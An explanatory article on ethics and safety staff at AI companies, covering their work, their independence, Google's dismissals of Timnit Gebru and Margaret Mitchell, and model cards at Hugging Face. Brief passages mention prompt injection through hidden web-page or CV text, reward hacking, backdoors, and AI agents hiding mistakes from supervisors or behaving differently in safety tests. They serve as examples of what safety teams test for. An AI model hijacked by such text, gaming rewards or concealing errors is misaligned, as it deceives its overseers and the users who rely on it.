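# Ethics and safety staff inside AI companies: their role, their independence and the disputes over them

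## What ethics and safety staff do in an AI company

Ethics and safety staff at artificial intelligence (AI) companies study, test for and try to reduce the harms of their employer's products. Some are researchers, and a few hold titles such as chief ethics scientist. Others review products before release, write the company's risk policies or run departments. Since 2020, several have had public disputes with their employers, mostly over how far anyone can act as a check on the company that pays them.

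Ethics and safety staff make up a small part of the workforce at AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), gives a count of roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or about 3.4%. The count is rough because there is no agreed definition of safety work. It ranges from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

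### Three kinds of work

Researchers on harms try to find out what a system gets wrong, who suffers for it and why. For example, a test might show that a system that reads medical scans catches 90 of 100 cancers in men but only 70 of 100 in women. The combined score of 80% hides this gap, so researchers score each group separately. They also have to choose a suitable measure. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked on AI ethics at several companies, discussed this in *Oversight of AI* (2024), her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. She suggested that for detecting cancer in women, recall (the share of real cancers that the system catches) may be a better guide than precision (the share of its alarms that are correct).

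Product reviewers examine a specific product that the company plans to release. At Microsoft, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), an employee answers a few factual questions about the planned release, and software then assigns the requirements that fit its level of risk. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features came up for review between July 2025 and June 2026. A central team, the Office of Responsible AI, also advises on "sensitive uses", meaning those that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 such cases in the same year. Over 30% of them involved AI agents and similar systems, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions.

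Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets Microsoft's assistant act on websites, is an ordinary case of this work. Hidden text on a web page can hijack the assistant's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. According to Microsoft, the developers listed the injection and privacy risks, staged realistic attacks (red teaming), added several layers of protection and released the feature as a preview with user controls. Microsoft chose this example itself, and its yearly review totals don't show how many reviews delayed or changed a product.

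Policy and reporting staff write the company's internal rules, track the law and tell outsiders what the products can and cannot do. Much of this is paperwork. When Microsoft released its image generator MAI-Image-1 in the European Union, it published a summary of the training data and a model card, which is a short document on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Its staff also analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws over the year.

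Many developers of the most capable models also publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers that had published one. In its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a public reporting scheme for AI developers, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Someone inside the company has to judge whether a risk meets that condition.

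### Ethics teams and safety teams

Companies often split this work between an ethics team, sometimes called "responsible AI", and a safety team. The ethics team deals with harms such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse of a product. The safety team tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and capabilities, including those that could lead to people losing control of the models. Both fields have older roots, but according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), they took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems in practice.

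Ethics work grew out of research on bias and fairness, and out of experiences like one that Mitchell described to the Senate. In 2015, as a researcher at Microsoft, she gave an AI system a series of photographs of an explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks. Researchers in this tradition ask where the data came from, who is affected by the errors and whether those people have any way to object. Their two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), date from 2018.

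Safety research started from a different worry, that machines far more intelligent than people could escape control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this worry to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned it into technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a trick instead of doing the task, and the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. OpenAI's *Research and releases* includes later studies in this line of work, on whether a model's written-out reasoning helps overseers and why AI agents behave differently in safety tests than in real use.

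Ethics and safety teams would check different things in an AI agent that screens job applications. An ethics team would check whether the agent ranks women or older applicants lower, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. A safety team would check whether the agent ever hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. Either team might also test whether an applicant can hijack the agent with hidden text in a CV.

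The research literature shows a similar pattern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost entirely in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) came up in the safety papers. Both fields worked on explaining how models reach their answers, faulty benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. They overlapped most directly on two questions about human values: how a system can learn what people want, and whose wishes should count.

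AI ethics and AI safety overlap more in their subjects than in their collaborations. Roytburg and Miller studied joint authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields are less separate than that figure suggests. By the study's own keyword labels, about half of the researchers with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) had work touching both.

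Some of the distance comes from real disagreement. Critics of safety research argue that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research answer that a call for justice is hard to turn into a change in a model. Mitchell holds that the solutions are "largely the same" for both, namely testing under controlled conditions which training data lead to which behaviour. This seems right for what a model copies from its data, such as bomb-making instructions, but less complete for reward hacking, which a model can discover on its own during training.

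The split between ethics and safety also affects staff, because management can expand a safety team and cut an ethics team in the same year. An ethics researcher may therefore learn little about her own job from a company's promise to take safety seriously.

### Why companies employ them

The simplest reason to test a product before release is that faults cost less to fix before millions of people are using it. A company that finds a prompt injection problem in testing avoids an emergency later.

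Reputation is another motive, and the one staff talk about most readily. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 people doing this work at 19 organisations. It found that catastrophic media attention was the most common prompt for action. Some interviewees used the fear of such attention to persuade colleagues, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) dates much of the hiring to the "techlash", the public turn against large technology companies around 2018. Critics soon accused the companies of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their concern for ethics to protect their image. Companies describe the same motive more favourably. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says that people must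 be confident AI works reliably and securely before they will adopt it widely.

Regulation gives companies a further reason to employ these staff, as Microsoft's survey of 100 laws suggests, because somebody has to know what each law requires and produce the documents. Recruitment is probably another reason, though it is harder to document. Researchers who worry about AI can choose among several employers, and the lack of a credible safety team gives them a reason to go elsewhere.

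Founders' convictions are another factor. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). There is no good reason to assume that they were insincere, but both also run growing commercial businesses. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in March 2026, while research of every kind, including safety, made up 12% and 7%. These shares are only a hint of the companies' priorities, because job advertisements show where a company wants to grow but provide little information about its current staff.

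A company's reason for employing ethics and safety staff affects how much influence they have. A company that fears bad headlines will listen to them most just after a scandal, while one preparing for a law will do what the law requires but perhaps no more.

### The conflict in the job

An effective reviewer will sometimes advise the company to delay a product it badly wants to sell, but the ordinary rewards of the job discourage such advice. Mitchell told the Senate that promotions and raises in the technology industry pushed workers to launch as much as possible, and that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". A company can see in its accounts the revenue it lost to a delay, but it has no record of the harm the delay prevented.

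The employer can also dismiss the reviewer. Most jobs in the United States are at-will, meaning the employer may end them at any time without giving a reason. The law forbids some dismissals, such as those based on race or sex or those that punish an employee for making a legally protected report, and an individual contract can promise more. But advising against a launch does not by itself bring an employee under any of these exceptions. Most European countries require a valid reason for dismissal, and a few comparable jobs, such as data protection officer in the EU, come with binding protection.

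A reviewer with a mortgage, or with a visa that depends on the job, may soften a report for fear of being fired, even if the company fires nobody and no manager applies pressure.

None of this makes in-house staff useless. They can test a model months before outsiders see it, read the internal data and talk to the engineers who built it. Managers, for their part, have to weigh things that a reviewer may not see, and reviewers can be wrong. The sensible question about any particular team is how much independence it has, and five features of its position help to answer it:

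- Reporting line: the chain of managers to whom the person or team answers. A reviewer who answers to the head of the product under review is in a weaker position than one who answers to the board.
- Decision rights: formal power to approve, delay or block a product. The power to advise is much less than this, and a job title rarely reveals which of the two its holder has. A workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran recommended a veto at several levels of an organisation.
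- Freedom to publish: whether staff may tell outsiders what they have found. A company may run a publication review, in which managers must approve a research paper before its authors submit it.
- Control of budget and computing power: whether the team can hire people and run tests without asking the product side. Tests on large models need the same scarce chips that train the next model.
- Protection from dismissal: any law, contract or company rule that makes it hard to remove someone for unwelcome advice.

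These features can be hard to see in an organisation chart. At Microsoft, the president and the chief technology officer jointly lead a Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the leaders of the responsible AI programme speak regularly to a committee of the board. The programme therefore reports to senior levels of the company, but the council's members are vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales, so some of the people overseeing the programme also run the work it reviews.

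An invented case shows how the features work together. A company is nine days from launching a voice assistant that reminds older people to take their medicine. A reviewer named Ruth finds that it gave the wrong dose in 3 of 200 test conversations, each time to someone with a strong regional accent. The test is so small that the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 23. Ruth wants to run another 5,000 conversations, but the computing power belongs to the product team, which needs it for the launch.

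Ruth answers to the head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch date. She can recommend a delay, but he can overrule her. He does, arguing that many customers now forget their medicine altogether and that every week of delay leaves them without reminders. After the launch, Ruth writes a paper on the accent problem, and the company holds it in publication review for six months. At the next reorganisation, the company cuts her post without giving a reason.

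Now suppose that Ruth reports to a risk officer outside the product team, has her own computing budget and can delay any launch for two weeks. She runs the 5,000 conversations in three days. If the error rate is 1 in 300, the company may launch on time with a warning. If it is 1 in 23, the head of product will probably want the delay himself. Her power to delay a launch would be much less useful if he could still dismiss her the following month. But if she could block launches indefinitely, she could keep a useful product from people who need it, and she would suffer as little from that mistake as the head of product does from his.

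## Google: the Ethical AI team and the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's Ethical AI team studied how AI affects society, including the effects of Google's own products. In the winter of 2020 to 2021, the team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a research paper. The dispute mostly concerned two of the five features of independence: freedom to publish and protection from dismissal.

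### The team, the AI principles and the outside council

Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in late 2016 and started the Ethical AI team. Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, joined in 2018, and the two led it together for about two years, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Gebru was already known for a 2018 study in which she and Joy Buolamwini found that face-analysis software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and made almost no mistakes with white men.

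The team probably had about a dozen people. They researched harms, devised ways to document them, such as the model card, and published the results. They could advise product teams but had no formal power to stop a launch.

They worked inside Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI lab. Gebru reported to Samy Bengio, a research manager. Megan Kacholia, a vice president, ranked above Bengio, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, ranked above her. Dean's division also built the technology that the team criticised. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Google's search engine relied on one of their models, BERT, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

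Other staff reviewed products using AI principles that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. The principles set seven aims, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias and accountability to people. They also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. A Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the principles and passed the hardest cases to a council of senior executives. Google wrote and interpreted the principles itself and could change them at any time.

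Google tried to bring in outsiders on 26 March 2019, when it announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council could only have given advice, and its members would have served at Google's invitation.

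### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The paper began as an exchange of Twitter messages between Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a lecture on the paper and its history, Bender (2022) recalls that seven authors wrote it in time for a conference deadline on 7 October 2020. Five of them worked at Google. The paper surveyed other people's research and included no new experiments.

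In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether the people building large language models had thought enough about the risks of size. These models are trained on huge amounts of text to predict missing or next words, and they were growing very fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, about 500 times as many.

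Bender and colleagues began with the carbon emissions and expense of training large language models. An earlier study had estimated that training a single translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The same study put the computing cost of a gain of 0.1 on a standard translation score at about $150,000. Bender and colleagues noted that the people of the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, yet nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi. High costs also restrict this research to rich organisations.

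A second argument was that even a very large collection of web text doesn't represent everyone equally, because some people write far more of the web than others and developers filter what they collect. OpenAI, for example, gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Developers of another large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but probably also many pages by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such data can reproduce the prejudices that remain in it.

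Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the wider problem of developers gathering so much text that nobody can later work out what is in it. They recommended collecting only as much data as the developer can afford to document. This recommendation was probably the most awkward part of the paper for a company like Google, since following it would have meant training on much less text when more text was producing better models.

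"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a language model strings words together according to probabilities learned from text, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random). Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to fluent language coming from someone who means something by it. The more fluent a wrong translation is, the less reason its reader has to suspect it. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues also worried that researchers were wasting effort chasing high scores on language tests with ever larger models, when they could have been studying how to build systems that understand language.

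The paper's warning about undocumented data still holds. So does its warning about people trusting fluent text, since a fluent mistake can mislead readers whether or not the model understands anything. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an event page from the institute that Gebru later founded, says that many of the predicted harms have happened. The paper's claim that these systems work without any reference to meaning has held up less well. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal picture of the board. When they altered the picture, the model's moves changed to match. Larger models have since solved mathematical problems that were new to them, so the research effort behind them was hardly wasted.

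### Google's objections

Dean set out the company's case in an email to staff on 3 December 2020, making one complaint about procedure and one about content. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed his email in full, below one by Gebru.

Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the team had shared this one a day before the deadline and its Google authors had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Bender says the paper cleared Google's approval process before submission, and Dean's email also acknowledges an approval. The two sides disagree about whether that approval was enough. Gebru said that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates. This could be true even if the finished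 draft arrived late.

It is less clear that Google normally enforced the rule. Fortune (2020) reported that members of the Ethical AI team disputed Dean's account. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews.

Dean objected to the paper's content, writing that it ignored relevant research. He said it described the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later gains in efficiency, and raised the problem of bias without discussing recent work on reducing it. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found 128 references, including several to work on smaller models and on measuring bias. The draft argued that these efforts were insufficient.

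Dean had a stronger case on energy than his critics usually allowed. In 2021 he and other Google researchers, led by David Patterson, published a paper arguing that the 284-tonne estimate was about 88 times too high for the search Google had run. The estimate had assumed less efficient hardware and misjudged how the search worked. But fixing this meant correcting a number and adding a paragraph, which authors routinely do after peer review, and Bender said she was open to adding references.

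### From the order to retract to Gebru's exit

Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a long article in Wired, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In late November 2020 Kacholia called Gebru into a video meeting, which by Gebru's account had appeared in her calendar two and a half hours earlier. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

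Gebru asked who had objected and what she could change. On Thanksgiving Day Bengio read her a document listing objections to the paper. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

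According to Gebru, the document was largely about the impression the paper gave of the technology and of Google's products, while Dean wrote a week later about missing research. The order suggests that the company cared about that impression, since removing the Google names would not fix a weak literature review but would stop the paper from appearing as Google's work. A company may reasonably decline to put its name to research it thinks is poor, but this is harder to justify when it acts on the advice of reviewers whom the authors cannot identify or answer.

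Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply on 27 November. On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove the names. The next day Gebru sent two emails.

In the first email, to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to prepare her team. Data Center Dynamics noted that neither Google nor Gebru published this email at the time, but Simonite's and Dean's descriptions of it are similar. Dean added that she had asked for the exact feedback and the name of every person consulted.

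The second email went to a list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Gebru told its members to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held the company's leaders to account for the results. She complained that women made up only about 14% of that year's hires in her part of the company. She also described the order to retract the paper and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google.

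On the evening of Wednesday 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday in Texas, Kacholia replied that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her, while Dean told staff that the company accepted "her decision to resign".

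Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but only conditionally, and had proposed agreeing on a date later. Google instead ended her employment immediately and cited her conduct as a reason, though an employer needs no reason to accept a resignation. Vice reported that Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation. "Firing" therefore describes the event better, although what Gebru had said about leaving allowed Google to call it a resignation.

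Kacholia pointed to the email to the list as the reason for the firing, while Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. The paper clearly started the dispute, but no public document shows how much the paper, the conditions and the email each influenced Google's managers, or whether they would have treated another manager the same way.

### The petition and Mitchell's dismissal

Google employees started an open letter that condemned the firing as research censorship. MIT Technology Review counted more than 1,400 staff signatures on 4 December. The campaign group No Tech For Tyrants put the final count at 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 outside supporters. The employees were about 2% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The signatories asked for a public account of the decision, a commitment to academic freedom and clear rules on how Google would review research. Some outside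 scientists also refused to review papers by Google researchers, according to Computing's *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru*. On 17 December, nine members of Congress wrote to Google to ask what had happened.

The conference accepted the paper anyway on 22 December. Bender says the main reviewers had finished before the story reached the press, when they did not yet know who had written the paper. This is some evidence that the draft met an ordinary academic standard. Google still did not allow its employees to sign it. The published version lists four authors, including a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", with a note that an employer required some of the seven people who wrote it to remove their names.

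Meanwhile, Mitchell was collecting evidence about the treatment of Gebru and calling on Google to apologise. In January, after Pichai met the leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that a company which had alienated Black women could either undo the damage or look for more Black people to like it.

Google locked Mitchell's account on about 19 January 2021 and said she had set off a security system. According to Simonite's sources inside the company, she had written a script to retrieve notes from her work email that recorded incidents of alleged discrimination. Google said she had taken thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts.

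Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), the company said a review had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct", including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that day, "I'm fired." The Business Standard reported that the dismissal followed recommendations from investigators and a review committee, and that her team received little explanation.

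Mitchell's use of a script is well documented, but the contents of the files are not. Both descriptions of the files may be accurate, because notes about discrimination at work usually contain private information about colleagues. Companies have good reason to forbid bulk copying of internal files, but Google was investigating an employee who was gathering evidence against it. It published neither a list of the files nor the committee's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have dismissed someone else for the same act.

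### What Google changed, and who left

Google announced the results of its inquiry into Gebru's exit internally on the day it dismissed Mitchell, but did not release the findings. Dean apologised for how he had handled the matter, according to NDTV, and the company promised to grade executives on diversity goals and hire more human resources staff. Axios reported that the goals would affect executives' pay. Dean also promised to change how Google handled certain employees' departures and how it reviewed papers on sensitive topics.

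Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced its review of sensitive topics that year, covering subjects such as bias and the analysis of faces and emotions. It also reported that managers had asked researchers to avoid casting Google's technology in a negative light in at least three papers. HOLO's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a short notice of Simonite's article, quotes an employee with experience of the process who said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. In February 2021 research managers told staff that they were testing a questionnaire to help authors judge in advance how risky a paper was. The questionnaire might have prevented a last-minute order like Kacholia's, but it gave authors no right to publish over a manager's objection.

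The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president and one of its few Black executives, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI within Google Research, as AFP reported. The Ethical AI team became part of the centre. Croak was more senior than Gebru or Mitchell had been, so the work gained a more powerful advocate, but it stayed within Dean's division.

Several people left in protest. In early 2021, David Baker, an engineering director who worked on user safety, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, resigned over Google's treatment of Gebru. Bengio resigned that spring, and Apple hired him in May, according to NDTV's news page on Mitchell. Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face later that year.

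Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google. It studies the effects of AI on marginalised groups, especially in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. One of its first projects used satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the Ethical AI team, left Google to join DAIR in 2022. The institute began with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, so no technology company can veto its papers, but its staff can't inspect companies' unreleased models. In a March 2023 statement, DAIR (2023) called for laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and the design of their models. In September 2026 Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize for work on social problems.

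Google later reorganised its remaining responsible-AI staff. In early 2024 it broke up the Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed products against the company's AI principles, and sent most of its members to the trust and safety department. That April, Pichai moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, which builds the company's main models, saying this would bring them closer to where the models are developed. The move also put them under leaders who are responsible for releasing models.

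Google also changed its AI principles. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of applications that it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and says it will go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

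The change weakened the position of product reviewers inside Google. Under the old text, a reviewer could object that a proposed system was a weapon, and her manager would have had to deny it or drop the project. Now she has to argue that the risks are too large compared with the benefits, and her managers decide how to weigh them. Mitchell told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people in ethical AI and that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Supporters of the change could answer that a blanket ban also rules out legitimate help for democratic armies.

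### How independent the team was

The Ethical AI team had more freedom in practice than its formal position suggests. Dean noted that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, and Simonite reports that Dean had encouraged her to think about the drawbacks of large language models. For two years the team published work that criticised common practice in its own industry. This freedom depended on the goodwill of the team's managers, and the team had very little protection once they objected.

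The Ethical AI team reported up through the executives responsible for the technology in question, and Gebru had no independent body to appeal to. Dean and Kacholia made the decision about the paper, and Dean then defended that decision to the staff. The team had no authority over products, but its lack of control over its own research mattered more here. Managers could reverse an approval weeks after the authors had submitted the paper.

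The paper was a survey of published research, which needs neither a budget nor computing power, so these played almost no part in the dispute. Managers could more easily have stopped a team that needed Google's chips to test its largest models, and they could have done so without ordering a retraction. The paper was still published mainly because Bender had tenure at a university. Google could remove its employees' names but could not withdraw the paper without her consent.

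Neither leader had effective protection from dismissal. Their fame, thousands of signatures and questions from Congress didn't help. Some of this vulnerability is hard to avoid, because a company has to be able to discipline a manager who breaks its security rules, whatever she works on. But Google could have asked someone outside the research division, and preferably outside the company, to decide whether Gebru's email and Mitchell's files justified ending their employment. That would have helped it answer the suspicion that it dismissed them for their criticism.

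## Hugging Face: the job of a chief ethics scientist

Hugging Face, which Mitchell joined after Google dismissed her, mainly distributes AI models that other people have built. It runs the Hub, a website where anyone can upload models and datasets for others to download, and publishes free software for building and running models. As its chief ethics scientist, Mitchell does research, programming and policy work. Her published biographies mention no power to approve or block anything.

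### The post and its powers

Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August 2021, when it had about 60 employees. She had left Google without severance and was living on consulting work, some of it for startups. In Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, she said she had spent years "retrofitting" ethical processes into companies built without them, and now wanted to work at one that had started with such values.

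One of Mitchell's first tasks was data governance for BigScience, a project in which Hugging Face and many outside researchers built a language model. Data governance means deciding who may hold, use and inspect data, and on what terms. Consent is a large part of the problem, since developers who copy text from the web rarely ask the people who wrote it. She hoped that within five years people would be able to contest the use of their words in training. This is technically difficult because a developer would have to find one person's text in an enormous collection and then remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

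Mitchell told Muller, in *Machine Learning Experts*, that she was also building tools for engineers, studying how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies to AI, and working on fairer hiring. She occasionally talked to a senator. The new role also let her prioritize coding, according to TWIML AI's *Data Rights, Quantification and Governance for Ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell* (2022).

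Mitchell still held the title in 2026, according to the biography published with *Curating Minds*, her keynote at a conference on recommender systems. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard says she currently works on data processing, responsible AI development and AI ethics. Her profile on the Hub lists her as a member of groups that work on evaluating models and rating their energy use.

Other employees have the duties that come closest to decision-making authority. Tech Policy Press' *Yacine Jernite* lists Jernite as head of the company's Machine Learning and Society team, to which Mitchell belongs. Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist, oversees content moderation policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli*. Since Mitchell neither heads the team nor runs moderation, the "chief" in her title probably refers to her seniority as a researcher.

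Hugging Face has the most power over other people's models through moderation. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, says that when users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible on the site, asking the owner to restrict access or make it private, or disabling access altogether. The newsletter does not specify who decides or whether an ethics researcher could insist on any of these measures.

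The company had earlier presented the lack of a central authority as a virtue. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), Mitchell wrote on behalf of an open group of employees who met as equals to discuss the effects of the company's work. They thought it critical that they were "not a dedicated team", because everyone in the company should share responsibility for ethics. Management would find it harder to cut a shared duty than a team, but if an engineer ignores that duty, colleagues who meet as equals can only try to persuade her.

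### The model card

Mitchell's best-known work is the model card, which she devised with colleagues at Google. She had been trying, with little success, to interest people at the company in testing models for fairness. Meanwhile Gebru, who had worked as an engineer at Apple, was proposing "datasheets" for datasets, modelled on the specifications that come with electronic parts. Mitchell realised that engineers whose careers depended on launches might take more interest in fairness if testing for it produced a document they could launch.

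Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. They filled one in for a model that detects smiles in photographs. In condensed form, it looks like this:

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Neural network by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
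| Intended use | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Age group and gender, as judged by annotators from appearance |
| Metrics | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age group, by gender and by the two combined |
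| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures, and the model infers nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The error rates by group are the most important part. Two of them are the reverse of recall and precision: the false negative rate (the share of smiles missed) and the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong). Here is an invented test on 1,000 photos of older men and 1,000 of younger women:

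| Group | Smiles missed | "Smiling" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older men | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |
| Younger women | 30 of 600 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Everyone | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 90 of 1,020 (9%) |

A "smiling" verdict on an older man is nearly three times as likely to be wrong as one on a younger woman.

The real detector had a similar fault. Its overall error rates were all between 4% and 14%, but its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups. It also missed more smiles among men in general. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments from an album, but perhaps not an app for a diverse group of people. They could not test it by skin type, a known source of errors in face analysis, because no public collection of smiling photos was labelled that way.

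A card also lets people compare versions of a model. The paper's second example was a system that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better. However, the card described the training data only in general terms and as "proprietary", which the proposal allowed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, so they also recommended outside audits.

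### How completely people fill in the cards

Hugging Face turned the proposal into a standard but voluntary format. Every model on the Hub has a page for a README text file, which the site treats as the model's card, and *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide for users, cites Mitchell's paper. In *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022), the company released a new template and a tool for people who don't program. Its *Annotated Model Card Template* recommends input from a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or ethicist. A student working alone is unlikely to have all three. *Building a model card*, part of Hugging Face's free course, says that a card is not required.

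When Mitchell joined, she wanted documentation to become the norm within a year. About a year later, in October 2022, only 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the Hub (43%) had some kind of card, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). But those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Many of the cards contained little about the models' faults. Liang and colleagues searched each card for keywords and found a section on training in 74.3%, on limitations in 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%. The last two sections were more common in cards for the 100 most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Developers who reported test results tended to give one score for the whole test, which leaves out the comparison between groups that the model card was designed to show.

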